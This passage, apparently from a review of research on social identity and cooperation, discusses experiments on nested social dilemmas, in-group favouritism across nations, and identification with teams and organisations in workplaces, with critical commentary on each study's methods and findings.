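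Promises probably explain much of the effect of discussion, but not Kramer and Brewer's results, because the students in their experiments worked alone and couldn't make promises. Identity may also help explain why promises work. If people kept their word purely out of a private sense of duty, they should keep it even when one member of the group hasn't promised. The finding that promises work only when everyone makes them fits Sugden's version of team reasoning, which also depends on confidence in the others.

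### Making one of three levels salient

Experiments with a single group can show only whether a stronger identity makes people more selfish or more cooperative. Nested dilemmas, in which people belong to a subgroup within a larger group, also show which group they choose to help. Wit and Kerr ran three experiments on this with groups of six, each split into two subgroups. In the first, they made one level salient at a time: the six individuals, the two subgroups or the collective.

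People became more concerned about whichever level was salient, whether self, subgroup or collective, and contributed more to it, as goal transformation predicts. They contributed least to the collective when Wit and Kerr categorized them as two subgroups.

In the next two experiments, Wit and Kerr looked for ways to undo this damage. In one, they made members of a person's own subgroup, the other subgroup or both stand out as individuals. In the other, they put people in a category they shared with members of the opposing subgroup. Both methods increased concern for the whole group and contributions to it.

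The success of individuation is surprising because Turner predicted that drawing attention to people as individuals would reduce cooperation within their group. But here it may have weakened the division that kept the two subgroups from seeing themselves as one collective. Gaertner and his colleagues found that treating six people as separate individuals made them like their former partners less, so individuation may still reduce goodwill within a subgroup even when it helps the collective.

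Small differences in how an organisation handles money can also make a division between subgroups salient. Polzer, Stewart and Simmons (1999), in *A Social Categorization Explanation for Framing Effects in Nested Social Dilemmas*, varied whether each subgroup's money started with its individual members, in the subgroup's account or in the collective account. The two subgroups' money could start in the same place or in different places.

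Participants allocated more to the collective account when both subgroups' money started in the same place, even if that was the individual or subgroup level. A tendency to leave money where it starts would not explain this, because it would make the collective account do best when all the money starts there. Polzer and colleagues explain the result with self-categorization theory. If one department controls its own budget and another draws on company funds, employees have one more reason to see two groups.

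The participants may also have found it harder to predict people whose starting position differed from their own. This would reduce their trust in the other subgroup without changing how much they cared about its members.

### When helping the subgroup harms outsiders

In the standard nested dilemma, giving to one's own subgroup does not affect the other subgroup, so it reveals little about hostility toward that subgroup. *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) added a version in which giving to one's own subgroup takes money from the other. *Parochial cooperation* means helping only one's own group, and *universal cooperation* means helping everyone.

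The players were in two randomly formed teams of four. For the first two experiments, the table shows what each player gained or lost when someone used one unit of their own money.

| Use of one unit | Giver | Each of 3 teammates | Each of 4 outsiders | All eight, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | €1.00 | 0 | 0 | €1.00 |
| Team pool, harmless version | €0.50 | €0.50 | 0 | €2.00 |
| Team pool, harmful version | €0.50 | €0.50 | −€0.25 | €1.00 |
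| Collective pool | €0.25 | €0.25 | €0.25 | €2.00 |

In the first experiment, 101 students put an average of 3.7 out of ten units in the team pool when it was harmless and 2.8 when it was harmful. The second experiment, with 174 participants, gave almost the same result (3.6 and 2.7). Tajfel and Turner's theory seems to predict the opposite preference, because the harmful version puts people's team further ahead.

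Prosocial people accounted for this difference. They invested less in their team when doing so hurt the other team, while proself people invested about the same amount in both versions. In the second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a mentally tiring task before the choice to test whether concern for outsiders depended on careful thought. The task had no detectable effect.

In both experiments, about two thirds of participants gave more to their team than to the collective, and about a fifth did the reverse. Aaldering and colleagues conclude that people prefer parochial to universal cooperation. Under their payoffs, a unit given to the team pool cost the giver 50 cents and a unit given to the collective pool cost 75, although they describe the personal costs as equal.

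The harmless team pool and the collective pool produced the same total of €2.00, so a person who cared equally about all seven others would choose the cheaper team pool, unless she cared about each of them more than about herself. She would also be less willing to contribute to the team pool when it hurt outsiders. Her choices would look parochial even though she had no preference for her team.

The researchers saw part of this problem, and their third experiment provides a better test. Its 169 participants could keep their money or divide it among a harmless team pool, a harmful team pool and a collective pool. For some participants, each euro in the collective pool now paid each of the eight people 40 cents, or €3.20 in total. Giving a euro to this pool instead of the harmless team pool cost the giver another 10 cents but brought the others an extra €1.30. Someone who cared about everyone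 equally, and enough to give, should have preferred the collective pool.

Yet these participants put as much into the harmless team pool as those whose collective pool paid only 25 cents each. Prosocial participants did not give less to the team either. This is the paper's strongest evidence that people favoured their team rather than just choosing the cheaper way to help.

Few participants in the third experiment wanted to hurt the other team. Of their ten euros, they put an average of €2.94 in the harmless team pool, €0.91 in the harmful one and €2.11 in the collective pool, and kept the rest. About 71 per cent put more in the harmless team pool than in the harmful one, and 8 per cent did the reverse. Even the less prosocial participants preferred the harmless pool, but by a smaller margin.

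These results support Brewer's distinction between favouring one's own group and wanting to hurt another. They do not fit well with Tajfel's matrix experiments, in which boys gave up some of their own group's money to increase its lead. But the boys could only give an outsider less, while players in the harmful version took away money that the outsider would otherwise have had. Many people probably see taking as worse than withholding, even when the resulting lead is the same.

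Aaldering and colleagues argue that their results favour bounded generalized reciprocity, partly because participants invested more in their team when they expected their teammates to do so. Investment in the team correlated with these expectations at 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second, and with identification at 0.09 and 0.27. Here too, participants reported their expectations after making their choices, so the correlations with expectations could partly reflect people assuming that others would act as they had.

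In the third experiment, participants who identified more strongly with their team also gave more to the collective pool (a correlation of 0.21) and kept less for themselves (−0.33). The identification scale may have measured a general willingness to cooperate as well as loyalty to the team. If so, its weak correlation with parochial giving is poor evidence about the effect of making the team more salient.

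### Adding a local option

In these experiments, players could always give to their subgroup's account. Pilgrim and colleagues removed that option for some players to test whether it draws money away from the whole group or encourages giving by people who would otherwise give nothing. They recruited 171 groups of six online. Each group played 20 rounds of a threshold game set in an imaginary area called Allshire, which had two towns of three players each.

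Each player had one coin per round. If at least four of the six invested in Allshire, each of the six received two coins, including those who had kept their coin. In the "balanced" condition, players could also invest in their own town. If two members did so, each of the town's three members received two coins. In the "global only" condition, the towns existed but players could not invest in them. The "global boost" condition had both options and raised the reward from Allshire to two and a half coins.

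| | Global only | Balanced | Global boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in the whole | 68.1% | 44.7% | 60.7% |
| Invested in own town | Not available | 26.9% | 12.1% |
| Kept the coin | 31.9% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Average earnings over 20 rounds | 34.6 coins | 32.4 coins | 41.6 coins |

The local option reduced investment in the whole group by about 23 percentage points without significantly reducing the share of coins that players kept. The higher reward restored most of that investment, again without significantly changing total cooperation, so both changes mainly affected which group people helped.

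The balanced players earned slightly less than players without the local option, despite having an additional source of income, probably because they coordinated poorly. If three players invest in Allshire, one invests in her town and two keep their coins, nobody receives a reward, even though four of the six have cooperated and would have met Allshire's threshold if they had all invested there. Groups met Allshire's threshold in 71.4 per cent of rounds without the local option and 43.2 per cent with it.

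This game therefore differs slightly from the nested dilemma with multipliers. In the balanced condition, four contributors could meet either Allshire's threshold or both towns' thresholds, and either outcome would earn the six players 14 coins in total. Investing in a town was not inherently worse for the whole group, so the experiment provides better evidence about how people choose between competing options for cooperation than about loyalty to a subgroup. The higher reward may have helped by giving players an obvious option to coordinate on, as well as by paying them more.

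Most players made the same choice in more than two thirds of rounds, and groups that kept succeeding usually relied on a stable core of contributors rather than on members taking turns. This can work well when only some members need to contribute to reach the threshold, but it leaves the same people contributing each time.

### Identity and success

Before the first round and after every fifth round, players moved the "Me" circle to show how close they felt to their own town, the other town and Allshire. Their scores before playing were already about 90 out of 100 for Allshire and slightly higher for their own town. People rarely form deep attachments to imaginary places within minutes, so some players may have been reporting that they belonged to the group rather than how much it meant to them.

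Even so, players whose scores showed they felt closer to Allshire than to their own town were more likely to invest in Allshire in the first round. Pilgrim and colleagues estimate that a ten-point difference raised the odds of choosing Allshire over the town by about a third. Success in the game cannot explain this result, because players gave these scores before playing. Comparing each player's two scores also reduces the influence of people who feel close to every group. The effect was small, though, since the average scores for the two groups differed by less than four points.

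After a group met a threshold, its members tended to identify more strongly with the town or the collective that had succeeded than they otherwise would have. Identification still fell during the game, and groups met Allshire's threshold less often as it went on.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not randomly decide which groups succeeded, so some groups might have cooperated better because their members were becoming friendlier for another reason. They did assign the reward at random, and when it was higher, identification with Allshire fell more slowly than identification with the town. The two fell at similar rates in the balanced condition. This suggests that making cooperation with the larger group more successful can protect people's attachment to it, although the players may have felt more positive about Allshire simply because it paid them more.

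Before anyone had played, players identified less with the other town when towns had their own accounts (an average of about 47 to 50) than when players could invest only in Allshire (63). The researchers had not planned this comparison, but players were randomly assigned to the different rules, so the rules are the likely cause. A separate account may have made the other town look like a competitor for investment. A company that gives each department its own budget might therefore lead employees to identify less with other departments, even before any disagreement.

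De Dreu and colleagues argued that cooperation produces identification, while Turner argued that identification produces cooperation. Experiments by Kramer and Brewer and by Wit and Kerr show that changing which group is salient can change cooperation even without previous success. In Allshire, identification also responded to success, so identification and cooperation can reinforce each other. A group that fails early may identify less and then cooperate less, while early success may slow this decline.

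Reverse causation is a problem for questionnaires that people fill in after working together, because success can itself strengthen identification. Measuring identification beforehand removes the influence of that success, but people in an existing organisation have nearly always worked together before.

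## Pooled results and comparisons across countries

Chen and Li found that people in groups with trivial labels favoured their own group at their own expense, while other experimenters found no such favouritism in similar games. Another experiment would not settle such disagreements, because every experiment has its own game, groups and participants. A *meta-analysis* converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) did this for experiments in which people could give up something to benefit a member of their own group or an outsider.

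### The average size of favouritism

In pooled experiments, people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by an average of d = 0.32. This figure is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual choices vary. If gifts out of a dollar have a standard deviation of 30 cents, a d of 0.32 means that fellow members get about 10 cents more than outsiders. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) report in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* that 212 experiments were pooled.

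The last column of the table shows, for each d, the chance that a randomly picked choice towards a fellow member is more generous than one towards an outsider, assuming choices follow a bell curve. Without favouritism, the chance would be 50 per cent.

| Experiments | d | Chance that the fellow member gets more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 59% |
| No mutual dependence, as in the dictator game | 0.19 | 55% |
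| Mutual dependence, as in social dilemmas | 0.42 | 62% |

Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew that they shared a group than when only one did, and when they chose at the same time rather than one after the other. All of this fits Yamagishi's theory that people help fellow members because they expect help in return. A partner who can't affect your earnings can't return your help in the game, and one who doesn't know you share a group has no special reason to help you. Someone who chooses second already knows what their partner did, so has less need to predict it from the partner's group.

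The dictator games fit Yamagishi's account less well. A selfish person who expected nothing back would treat everyone alike, yet participants still slightly favoured members of their own group. Yamagishi's supporters can attribute this to habit, while identity theorists can take it as evidence that people care more about fellow members.

Identity theorists can also explain the effect of mutual dependence without mentioning expectations. In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient gets exactly what the giver gives up, whereas in a social dilemma the experimenter usually multiplies the gift. Chen and Li estimated that a person who has more money than the recipient will give up a dollar if a fellow group member gains more than $1.11 from it, or an outsider more than $2.10. Such a person would give nothing to either in the dictator game, but if the experimenter doubled her gifts, she would give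 to the fellow member and not to the outsider. Favouritism would then be greater in the social dilemma even if she expected nothing from anyone.

This reply does not explain why it matters what the partner knows. To explain that, identity theorists have to rely on Brewer's argument that trust based on a shared identity requires both people to know they share it. They then give up the simpler claim that people just value fellow members' earnings more.

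Balliet and colleagues also concluded that discrimination came from favouring the in-group rather than from treating outsiders badly. This conflicts with Chen and Li's finding that dividing people into groups mostly harmed dealings between the groups. The pooled result deserves more weight because it does not depend on a single design. Still, games that let people give or withhold money, but not attack anyone, are a weak test of hostility.

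### When only one person knows

Dictator game experiments may differ from social dilemma experiments in many ways besides mutual dependence, so it is more informative to change one condition while the same people play the same game. Yamagishi and Mifune did this in 2009 with 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University in Japan.

The students took part in same-sex sessions of eight and joined a Klee or a Kandinsky group according to their taste in paintings. Each then played six prisoner's dilemma games with changing partners. In each game, both players had 100 yen, about a dollar, and decided how much to give the other, who received double that amount. They learned their total earnings only at the end, and neither the other students nor the experimenter they met could tell how much anyone had given.

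In two of the games, the students did not know their partner's group, which provided a baseline. In two others, one with a fellow member and one with an outsider, both players knew each other's group. In the remaining two, the student knew the partner's group and knew that the partner did not know the student's.

When both partners knew each other's group, men gave a fellow member about 14 yen more than a partner of unknown group, and women gave about 10 yen more. Outsiders received almost the same as partners of unknown group, so there was no sign of spite. Both sexes also expected 12 or 13 yen more from a fellow member than from a partner of unknown group.

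When the partner did not know which group a student belonged to, students no longer expected more from fellow members. Women then treated the two groups alike, as Yamagishi's theory predicts. Men still gave more to fellow members (d = 0.46), which fits goal transformation better because they did not expect more from them.

Yamagishi and Mifune had predicted this kind of favouritism among men, on the theory that men evolved to compete in coalitions, but had also predicted spite towards outsiders. They suspect that earlier experiments missed the sex difference because the groups were mixed-sex. The difference is still uncertain, because the partner's knowledge had a significant effect on women's favouritism and not on men's, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the sexes differ.

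### Reputation inside and outside the group

Yamagishi's theory also holds that people care more about their reputation among fellow members than among outsiders. Mifune and Yamagishi (2015), in *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation*, found some support for this among 92 non-students. Participants favoured their own group only when both players knew which group each belonged to, and in that condition those who worried more about being judged badly showed more favouritism.

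Later evidence is mixed. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, cite a 2024 study that failed to replicate this correlation. They also cite several experiments in which concern for reputation raised cooperation with outsiders as much as with fellow members, and a study in which people expected outsiders to be as willing as fellow members to gossip about them. By contrast, experiments have consistently supported the idea that people expect more cooperation from their own group.

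Tateishi and Imada asked instead how people judge others. When a colleague refuses to help someone, an observer may simply think worse of her, or may first check whether the person she refused ever helps anybody. In mathematical models, cooperation based on reputation is stable only if observers check this, because otherwise people who refuse to help free riders lose their own good reputation. But keeping track of who deserved help takes effort, so people might do it only within their own group.

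To test this, the researchers divided 604 Japanese participants into Klee and Kandinsky groups and showed each of them 16 scenarios in which a donor either gave money to a recipient or didn't. The recipient had given to others in all of the previous five rounds or in none. Participants rated the donor's reputation from 0 to 100.

Participants rated donors who refused a generous recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused an ungenerous one, and this gap did not depend on group membership. When the donor gave, the recipient's reputation affected the donor's rating by about 6 points more if the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group than if both were outsiders.

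This is modest support for the theory. People seem to track reputations a little more closely inside their own group, but they also track them outside it. The difference did not clearly carry over to behaviour. When participants said whether they themselves would give to each donor, the effect of the recipient's reputation was not detectably different inside the group than outside it. Participants were also more willing to give to a donor who had refused a generous recipient than to one who had refused an ungenerous recipient, which Tateishi and Imada could not explain.

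### Trust and cooperation between nations

Minimal groups, such as people who prefer Klee's paintings, make clean experiments, but their members share little else. People in the same nation share taxes, wars and football teams, and researchers can compare many nations using the same game.

In *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) used the *trust game*, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Partners came from the player's own country, another country or an unknown country. Participants trusted compatriots more and returned more money to them. Trust and cooperation increased across the societies when people's reputations were at stake.

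De Dreu (2018), in *Giving decision-makers nondiagnostic person information promotes trust within and across nations*, objected that the main comparison grouped foreigners with strangers. Suppose people send 60 per cent of their money to compatriots, 58 per cent to foreigners and 50 per cent to strangers. Compatriots then receive 6 points more than the average of the other two groups, but only 2 points more than foreigners. De Dreu pointed out that in the actual data, participants trusted strangers least and trusted foreigners almost as much as compatriots. He took this to mean that any detail about a partner, even an uninformative one, makes it easier to see them as a person and trust them. The objection weakens the study as evidence of national favouritism, but it does not show that people ignored nationality.

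*Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2023) found that, in a trust game with 3,236 people in 17 societies, those who identified more strongly with their nation favoured compatriots more. This supports social identity theory better than the experiments by Aaldering and Imada, where identification with a new laboratory group only weakly predicted favouritism. People may need years with a group before differences in identification have much effect.

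The same experiment counted against the *material security* hypothesis, which holds that people rely on their own group when they can't rely on courts and governments. Participants who saw their national institutions as trustworthy and benevolent favoured compatriots more, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Perhaps they expected those institutions to make compatriots behave well, or perhaps trust in the state is part of national feeling.

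The largest of these experiments, by Romano, Sutter and colleagues, involved 18,411 people in 42 nations. Each made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, with compatriots, foreigners and strangers as partners. For each decision they had 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average wage in their country, and whatever they gave away doubled. Most participants played for imaginary money, but in three countries the researchers paid some of them and found no difference in favouritism between paid and unpaid participants.

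People cooperated more with compatriots in every nation, and the difference was significant in 39. The average difference was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. This comparison also combines foreigners with strangers, although a separate analysis again suggested that people favoured compatriots rather than treated foreigners badly. The rule of law, religiosity and exposure to disease did not explain which nations showed more favouritism. Overall cooperation varied much more, from 34 per cent of the money in Japan to 49 per cent in Bolivia.

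Half of each person's decisions were private, and the researchers said they would publish the other half online under a pseudonym. Publication made people more cooperative towards everyone but did not increase favouritism towards compatriots. It should have increased favouritism if people favour compatriots to protect their reputation among them. This is a fairly weak test, though, because decisions published under a pseudonym have little effect on a person's reputation among people they know. As Yamagishi would expect, participants predicted more cooperation from compatriots, and those predictions were associated with favouritism.

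### Minimal groups in 20 countries

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, studied a wide range of countries using artificial groups, which lack the shared history of nations. They assigned 1,850 people to groups through a colour-identification task and then had each compete with an outsider for a bonus. In 58 decisions, participants chose between an option that paid them the most and one that paid them slightly less but gave their partner much more. Their webcams recorded where on the screen they looked.

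The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the partner was a fellow member. The probability of being generous rose by a smaller factor. For example, someone who is generous to outsiders 20 per cent of the time has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.57 gives odds of 1.14, which corresponds to being generous to fellow members 53 per cent of the time.

Even so, a standard conversion turns this odds ratio into a d of roughly 0.8, about four times the pooled figure for games without mutual dependence. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that accounts for each person's generosity. But the competition for a bonus probably strengthened the effect, as the researchers intended, and participants who saw dozens of partners labelled by team may have concluded that the label was supposed to matter.

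People who were more generous in general also discriminated more. This makes sense because a person who picks the selfish option every time treats both groups equally.

Participants took slightly longer and looked at more information when deciding about a fellow member. Across all countries, they did not look more at their partner's payoff, which they might have done if shared membership made them care more about it. In some countries they looked at it more, and in others less.

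Favouritism appeared in every country but varied substantially in size. It was stronger where governments were less effective, as the material security hypothesis predicts, but also in more religious and more individualistic countries, where Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup had expected less of it. With only 20 countries and several overlapping traits, it is hard to tell which trait is responsible. The 17-country and 42-nation experiments did not support the material security hypothesis, so this one favourable result is not enough to accept it.

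### The people behind the average

A small average can mean that nearly everyone favours their own group slightly or that people differ a great deal. If 48 of 100 people give compatriots 2 units more than they give others, 32 give compatriots 2 units less and 20 make no distinction, compatriots get 0.32 units more on average. The average would be the same if all 100 people gave compatriots 0.32 units more.

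*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) reanalysed the 42-nation data and found that 48 per cent of participants cooperated more with compatriots, 32 per cent cooperated less with them, and 20 per cent treated everyone the same. The original analysis had already found far more variation within nations (standard deviation 1.25) than between them (0.13).

Some of this variety is probably noise. Each person made only four decisions about compatriots, so someone with no preference who varied her gifts at random would usually appear to favour one side slightly. If nobody had any preference and 20 per cent came out exactly even, the rest would split 40 to 40. The observed split of 48 to 32 shows that "people favour their own nation" is a poor prediction about any one person, but it does not show that a third of people prefer foreigners.

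Most of *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* concerns a different game, in which people can harm each other. An attacker and a defender each have 10 units and secretly decide how many to spend. Both lose whatever they spend, but if the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. Across 51 nations, people spent more on both attack and defense against compatriots than against others, although Romano, Gross and De Dreu had expected people to fight less with compatriots.

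In a further experiment in Britain, the same participants trusted compatriots more in a trust game and attacked them more in the contest, and the two tendencies were unrelated. Goal transformation does not easily explain this, since a person who gives more weight to a fellow member's payoff should be more reluctant to take it. A theory based on reputation does not explain it much better. The researchers link the effect to a sense that resources within the group are scarce, which makes sense if compatriots compete for the same jobs and houses. An organisation could likewise have departments whose members readily help each other but fight each other hardest over the department's budget.

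Local conditions also matter. Ross and Pisor conclude in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* that favouring one's own group is not universal, and that communities may be able to reduce conflict by removing the causes of perceived unfairness. Romano, Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies in less industrialised societies found larger differences between populations than their own study did.

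### Identification with humanity

If nationality can limit cooperation, identifying with a larger group might extend it. In studies published in 2009 and 2011, Nancy Buchan and her colleagues found that people who identified more with the world as a whole cooperated more at the global level. The studies left open whether such people cooperate less locally. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) examined this question with data from the same project in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*.

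The project recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each participant made three decisions about 10 tokens. In the first, they could keep tokens or give them to an account shared by four local people. The other two decisions were nested dilemmas, which added an account for 12 people. These people came from three places in the same country in one decision and from three countries in the other.

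| Use of one token | Giver | Each other local member | Each of 8 people elsewhere | Everyone, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Local account | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| National or world account | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

Under these payoffs, someone who cares equally about all 11 others never does best by choosing the local account. She does best by giving to the larger account if she values each of their payoffs at more than about 27 per cent of her own, and by keeping the token otherwise. So people who gave locally probably cared more about their neighbours than about the others, or expected more from them.

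After the decisions, participants rated how attached they felt to their local community, their country and the world, how strongly they defined themselves as members of each, and how close they felt to the other members. Those who identified more with the world cooperated more at all three levels, even after the researchers controlled for local and national identification. Local identification was not significantly related to cooperation at any level. National identification tended to go with less cooperation, particularly at the local level.

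People can therefore be attached to the world without being less attached to their town, which is consistent with Brewer's idea of "concentric loyalties". They still have to choose where their money goes, because a token in the world account can't also go to the neighbours. The result doesn't refute Turner's claim that one level of identity suppresses the others at a given moment, since Grimalda and colleagues measured lasting attachments, not which identity was salient at the time.

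Expectations seem to be part of the explanation. People with a strong global identity expected others to contribute more. They predicted local and national contributions as accurately as everyone else, but overestimated contributions to the world account by more than others did. Some of their generosity towards the world may therefore depend on optimistic expectations that experience would correct.

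The researchers measured global identity rather than assigning it, so they cannot show that it caused the cooperation. Generous people may both share money and feel close to humanity. Controlling for the other two identities helps to rule out a general tendency to rate every group highly, but not this possibility. Participants also reported their identity after giving tokens, so giving to the world may have led them to report a stronger attachment to it. Kramer and Brewer avoided both problems by randomly assigning the salient identity before students made their choices, though only for a single session and with a much smaller shared group.

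## Surveys and field studies in organisations

Researchers can make students feel like residents of their town for an hour, but they cannot create identification that lasts for years, such as a nurse's with her hospital. Most research on identification at work therefore measures the identities people already have and compares them with how well those people work with other teams. These groups matter more to their members than laboratory groups do, but cause and effect are harder to separate.

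### Measuring identification at work

Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a set of statements about their team, and then with the same statements about the organisation. Porck, Matta and colleagues (2019), in *Social Identification in Multiteam Systems*, used eight such pairs. One statement was "I feel strongly affiliated with this subteam", and the paired statement had "organization" in place of "subteam". Another was about whether it was important to the person that others saw them as a member. People answered on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score for the team and one for the organisation.

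People's scores for identification with their team and with their organisation usually rise and fall together. In the study by Porck and colleagues, they correlated at 0.61. This is partly because the team is part of the organisation, so an engineer who enjoys working in her department is also enjoying her job at the company. Some people also become attached to any group they join, or tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Because few people identify strongly with one group and weakly with the other, the separate effects of the two identities are hard to estimate.

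A questionnaire also gives a single score, although the salience of team and organisational identification changes during the workday. *Dynamic Identification*, a 2025 article, is about these fluctuations. Someone who identifies equally with their team and the organisation may still help a colleague from another department in the morning and refuse in the afternoon.

### Several teams with one shared goal

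After a serious road accident, a fire crew may cut the driver out of the car, paramedics may keep her alive on the way to hospital, and a surgical team may operate on her. Each team has its own goal, but all three share the goal of saving her life. Organisational researchers use the term *multiteam system* for two or more teams that depend on each other and pursue at least one shared goal as well as their own. Military units often work this way too. The shared goal is superordinate in Sherif's sense because no team can reach it alone. Unlike the boys at Robbers Cave, the teams usually have different skills, so a paramedic who neglects her own job to help the surgeons may harm the patient.

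Porck and colleagues predicted that systems made up of several teams would work worse when members identify with the whole system, the reverse of what many researchers expected. They argued that a large system has few settled norms, so people who define themselves by it must work out what a good member does, which tires them. A team gives its members a more concrete job, and a leadership team can coordinate the teams.

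They tested this on 289 American undergraduates in a simulation in which teams used drones to find and destroy enemy targets. The students formed 66 teams of four or five, which trained separately for two months and then combined into 22 systems of three teams each. In each system, one team gathered intelligence, one ran the operations and one led the system. Every system played three sessions over about four months. The students rated their identification before each session, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each system.

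In the third session, the researchers made the task more complex by adding unknown types of target. On this task, systems did better when members identified more with their team and worse when they identified more with the system. With the other identification score held constant, performance was about 0.6 standard deviations higher for an extra tenth of a point of team identification and about 0.5 lower for an extra tenth of a point of system identification. Neither relationship was statistically significant on the two simpler tasks.

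These effects are very large for such small differences, and they nearly cancel out when both scores rise together. Over all the sessions, neither team identification (−0.05) nor system identification (−0.06) had a noticeable correlation with performance by itself. The result is therefore about the balance between the two identities, and it depends on a statistical model separating two scores that mostly moved together, using only 22 sessions of the complex task. The complex task also always came last, so its effects could partly reflect practice, boredom or four months of acquaintance.

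Another problem with the evidence about tiredness is that teams may have felt drained because they had done badly. Students reported how unfocused they felt before and after each session, and the explanation relies on the later report, which they gave after watching their score build up for two hours. Porck and colleagues controlled for how tired the students were at the start, but this does not rule out an effect of the score.

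*Effects of Dual Identification* (2016) reports the opposite result from another computer simulation, also with three sessions. Systems performed better when members identified with the whole, and lower conflict between the teams partly explained this. Team identification affected conflict at first, but less so over time. The presence of a leadership team might matter here. A team probably loses little by concentrating on its own work if someone else is coordinating, whereas teams that have to settle their differences themselves may need a stronger sense of belonging together.

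Identification with the larger system can also grow. *Mind the identification gap* (2024) reports a gap between people's identification with their team and with the system, which was wider in larger systems. The gap narrowed over time, mostly because people came to identify more with the system while their identification with the team stayed the same. A new common identity therefore need not replace the old one. Teams whose members identified with them were also more innovative, but this mattered less where identification with the system was high, perhaps because either attachment can make up for a lack of the other.

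Averages can hide differences between teams. A system of three teams scores 3.5 if every team scores 3.5, but also if two score 4.5 and the third 1.5. In the second case, two teams might pass on everything they know to a third that keeps its own information to itself. Mell, DeChurch and colleagues (2020), in *Identity Asymmetries*, study information exchange in systems where some teams identify mainly with themselves and others mainly with the whole.

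### People who deal with other teams

Much of the contact between teams goes through a few people, called *boundary spanners*, such as a ward manager who arranges transfers with another ward. Richter, West and colleagues (2006), in *Boundary spanners' identification, intergroup contact and effective intergroup relations*, studied them in 53 work groups from five health-care organisations. They asked whether a boundary spanner's loyalty to her own group helps or harms that group's relations with others, judged by how harmonious and productive those relations were.

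Richter and colleagues studied boundary spanners, the members who deal with other groups on their own group's behalf. Boundary spanners' loyalty to their own group went with better relations between groups when they also identified with the organisation, as the idea of dual identity predicts. The link was strongest among those who identified highly with the organisation and met other groups often, although the study found only limited support for an effect of contact in general.

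A ward manager who is loyal to both her ward and the hospital may want her ward to do well and see helping other wards as part of that. But good relations between wards could also have produced these loyalties. Help from other wards could lead her to think well of the whole hospital, and their praise could make her proud of her own ward.

Another health-care study, *Intergroup behaviour in organizations*, surveyed 112 members of 17 work groups in a community service. People who identified strongly with their work group rather than with the organisation showed more in-group favouritism. Staff also discriminated between groups when distributing resources, but the strength of their identification with their own group did not predict how much they discriminated.

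### Accepting a leader's decision

Leaders cannot always give people the outcome they want, but they can control how fairly and politely they treat them. *Leadership and the management of conflicts in diverse groups* (Huo, Molina and colleagues, 2005) summarises earlier surveys on the link between fair treatment and workers' acceptance of a supervisor's decision. The link was stronger when the supervisor came from the worker's own ethnic group. When the supervisor came from another ethnic group, the link was stronger among workers who identified strongly with the organisation. How strongly they identified with their ethnic group made no difference.

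The surveys measured the identities workers already had. They did not test what happens when an institution emphasises one identity and ignores another, so they cannot show that leaders need only strengthen the common identity, even if the results seem to suggest it. Huo and colleagues ran this test in two experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

In the first experiment, 161 male and female students did a difficult word-recognition task under a supervisor of the opposite sex, whom they met only through a computer. All learned that they had scored 47 points, three too few to enter a $100 lottery. Some received an apologetic message saying that the supervisor had followed the rules, and others a rude one saying that the supervisor had compared them with experts instead of students. The researchers had told each student that the study was about differences between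 universities, between men and women, or both. In the second experiment, with 78 women, the researchers told some that both differences were important and others that gender was not worth studying.

The table shows how positively the students reacted to the decision, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Identities the researchers emphasised | Fair treatment | Unfair treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
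| First experiment: university and gender | 6.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| First experiment: university only | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| First experiment: gender only | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Second experiment: university and gender | 6.4 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Second experiment: university only, gender dismissed | 6.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |

Fair treatment made a statistically significant difference only when the researchers had acknowledged both identities. Huo and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to take an institution's treatment of them seriously when they see that it respects their subgroup, and may stop caring what it thinks of them when it ignores their subgroup.

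There is only limited evidence that treatment mattered more when both identities were acknowledged. The same pattern appeared in both experiments, which gives it some support, but the tests comparing this condition with the others were not significant in either. Acknowledging both identities did not make students more accepting on average, and most of the difference came from a stronger reaction to the rude message. If a company recognises its departments as well as the common identity, fair managers may therefore gain only a little support, while unfair managers may lose a good deal of it.

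### Mergers

After a merger, employees are expected to adopt a common identity while many still identify with their old organisation. In their review of earlier research, Huo and colleagues conclude that a shared identity helps people accept a merger, but that those who value their old group also need some recognition of it. This agrees with the laboratory experiments on dual identity, but is harder to reconcile with the results for the bankers described earlier. Those with a stronger sense of being two subgroups in one merged bank tended to show more bias.

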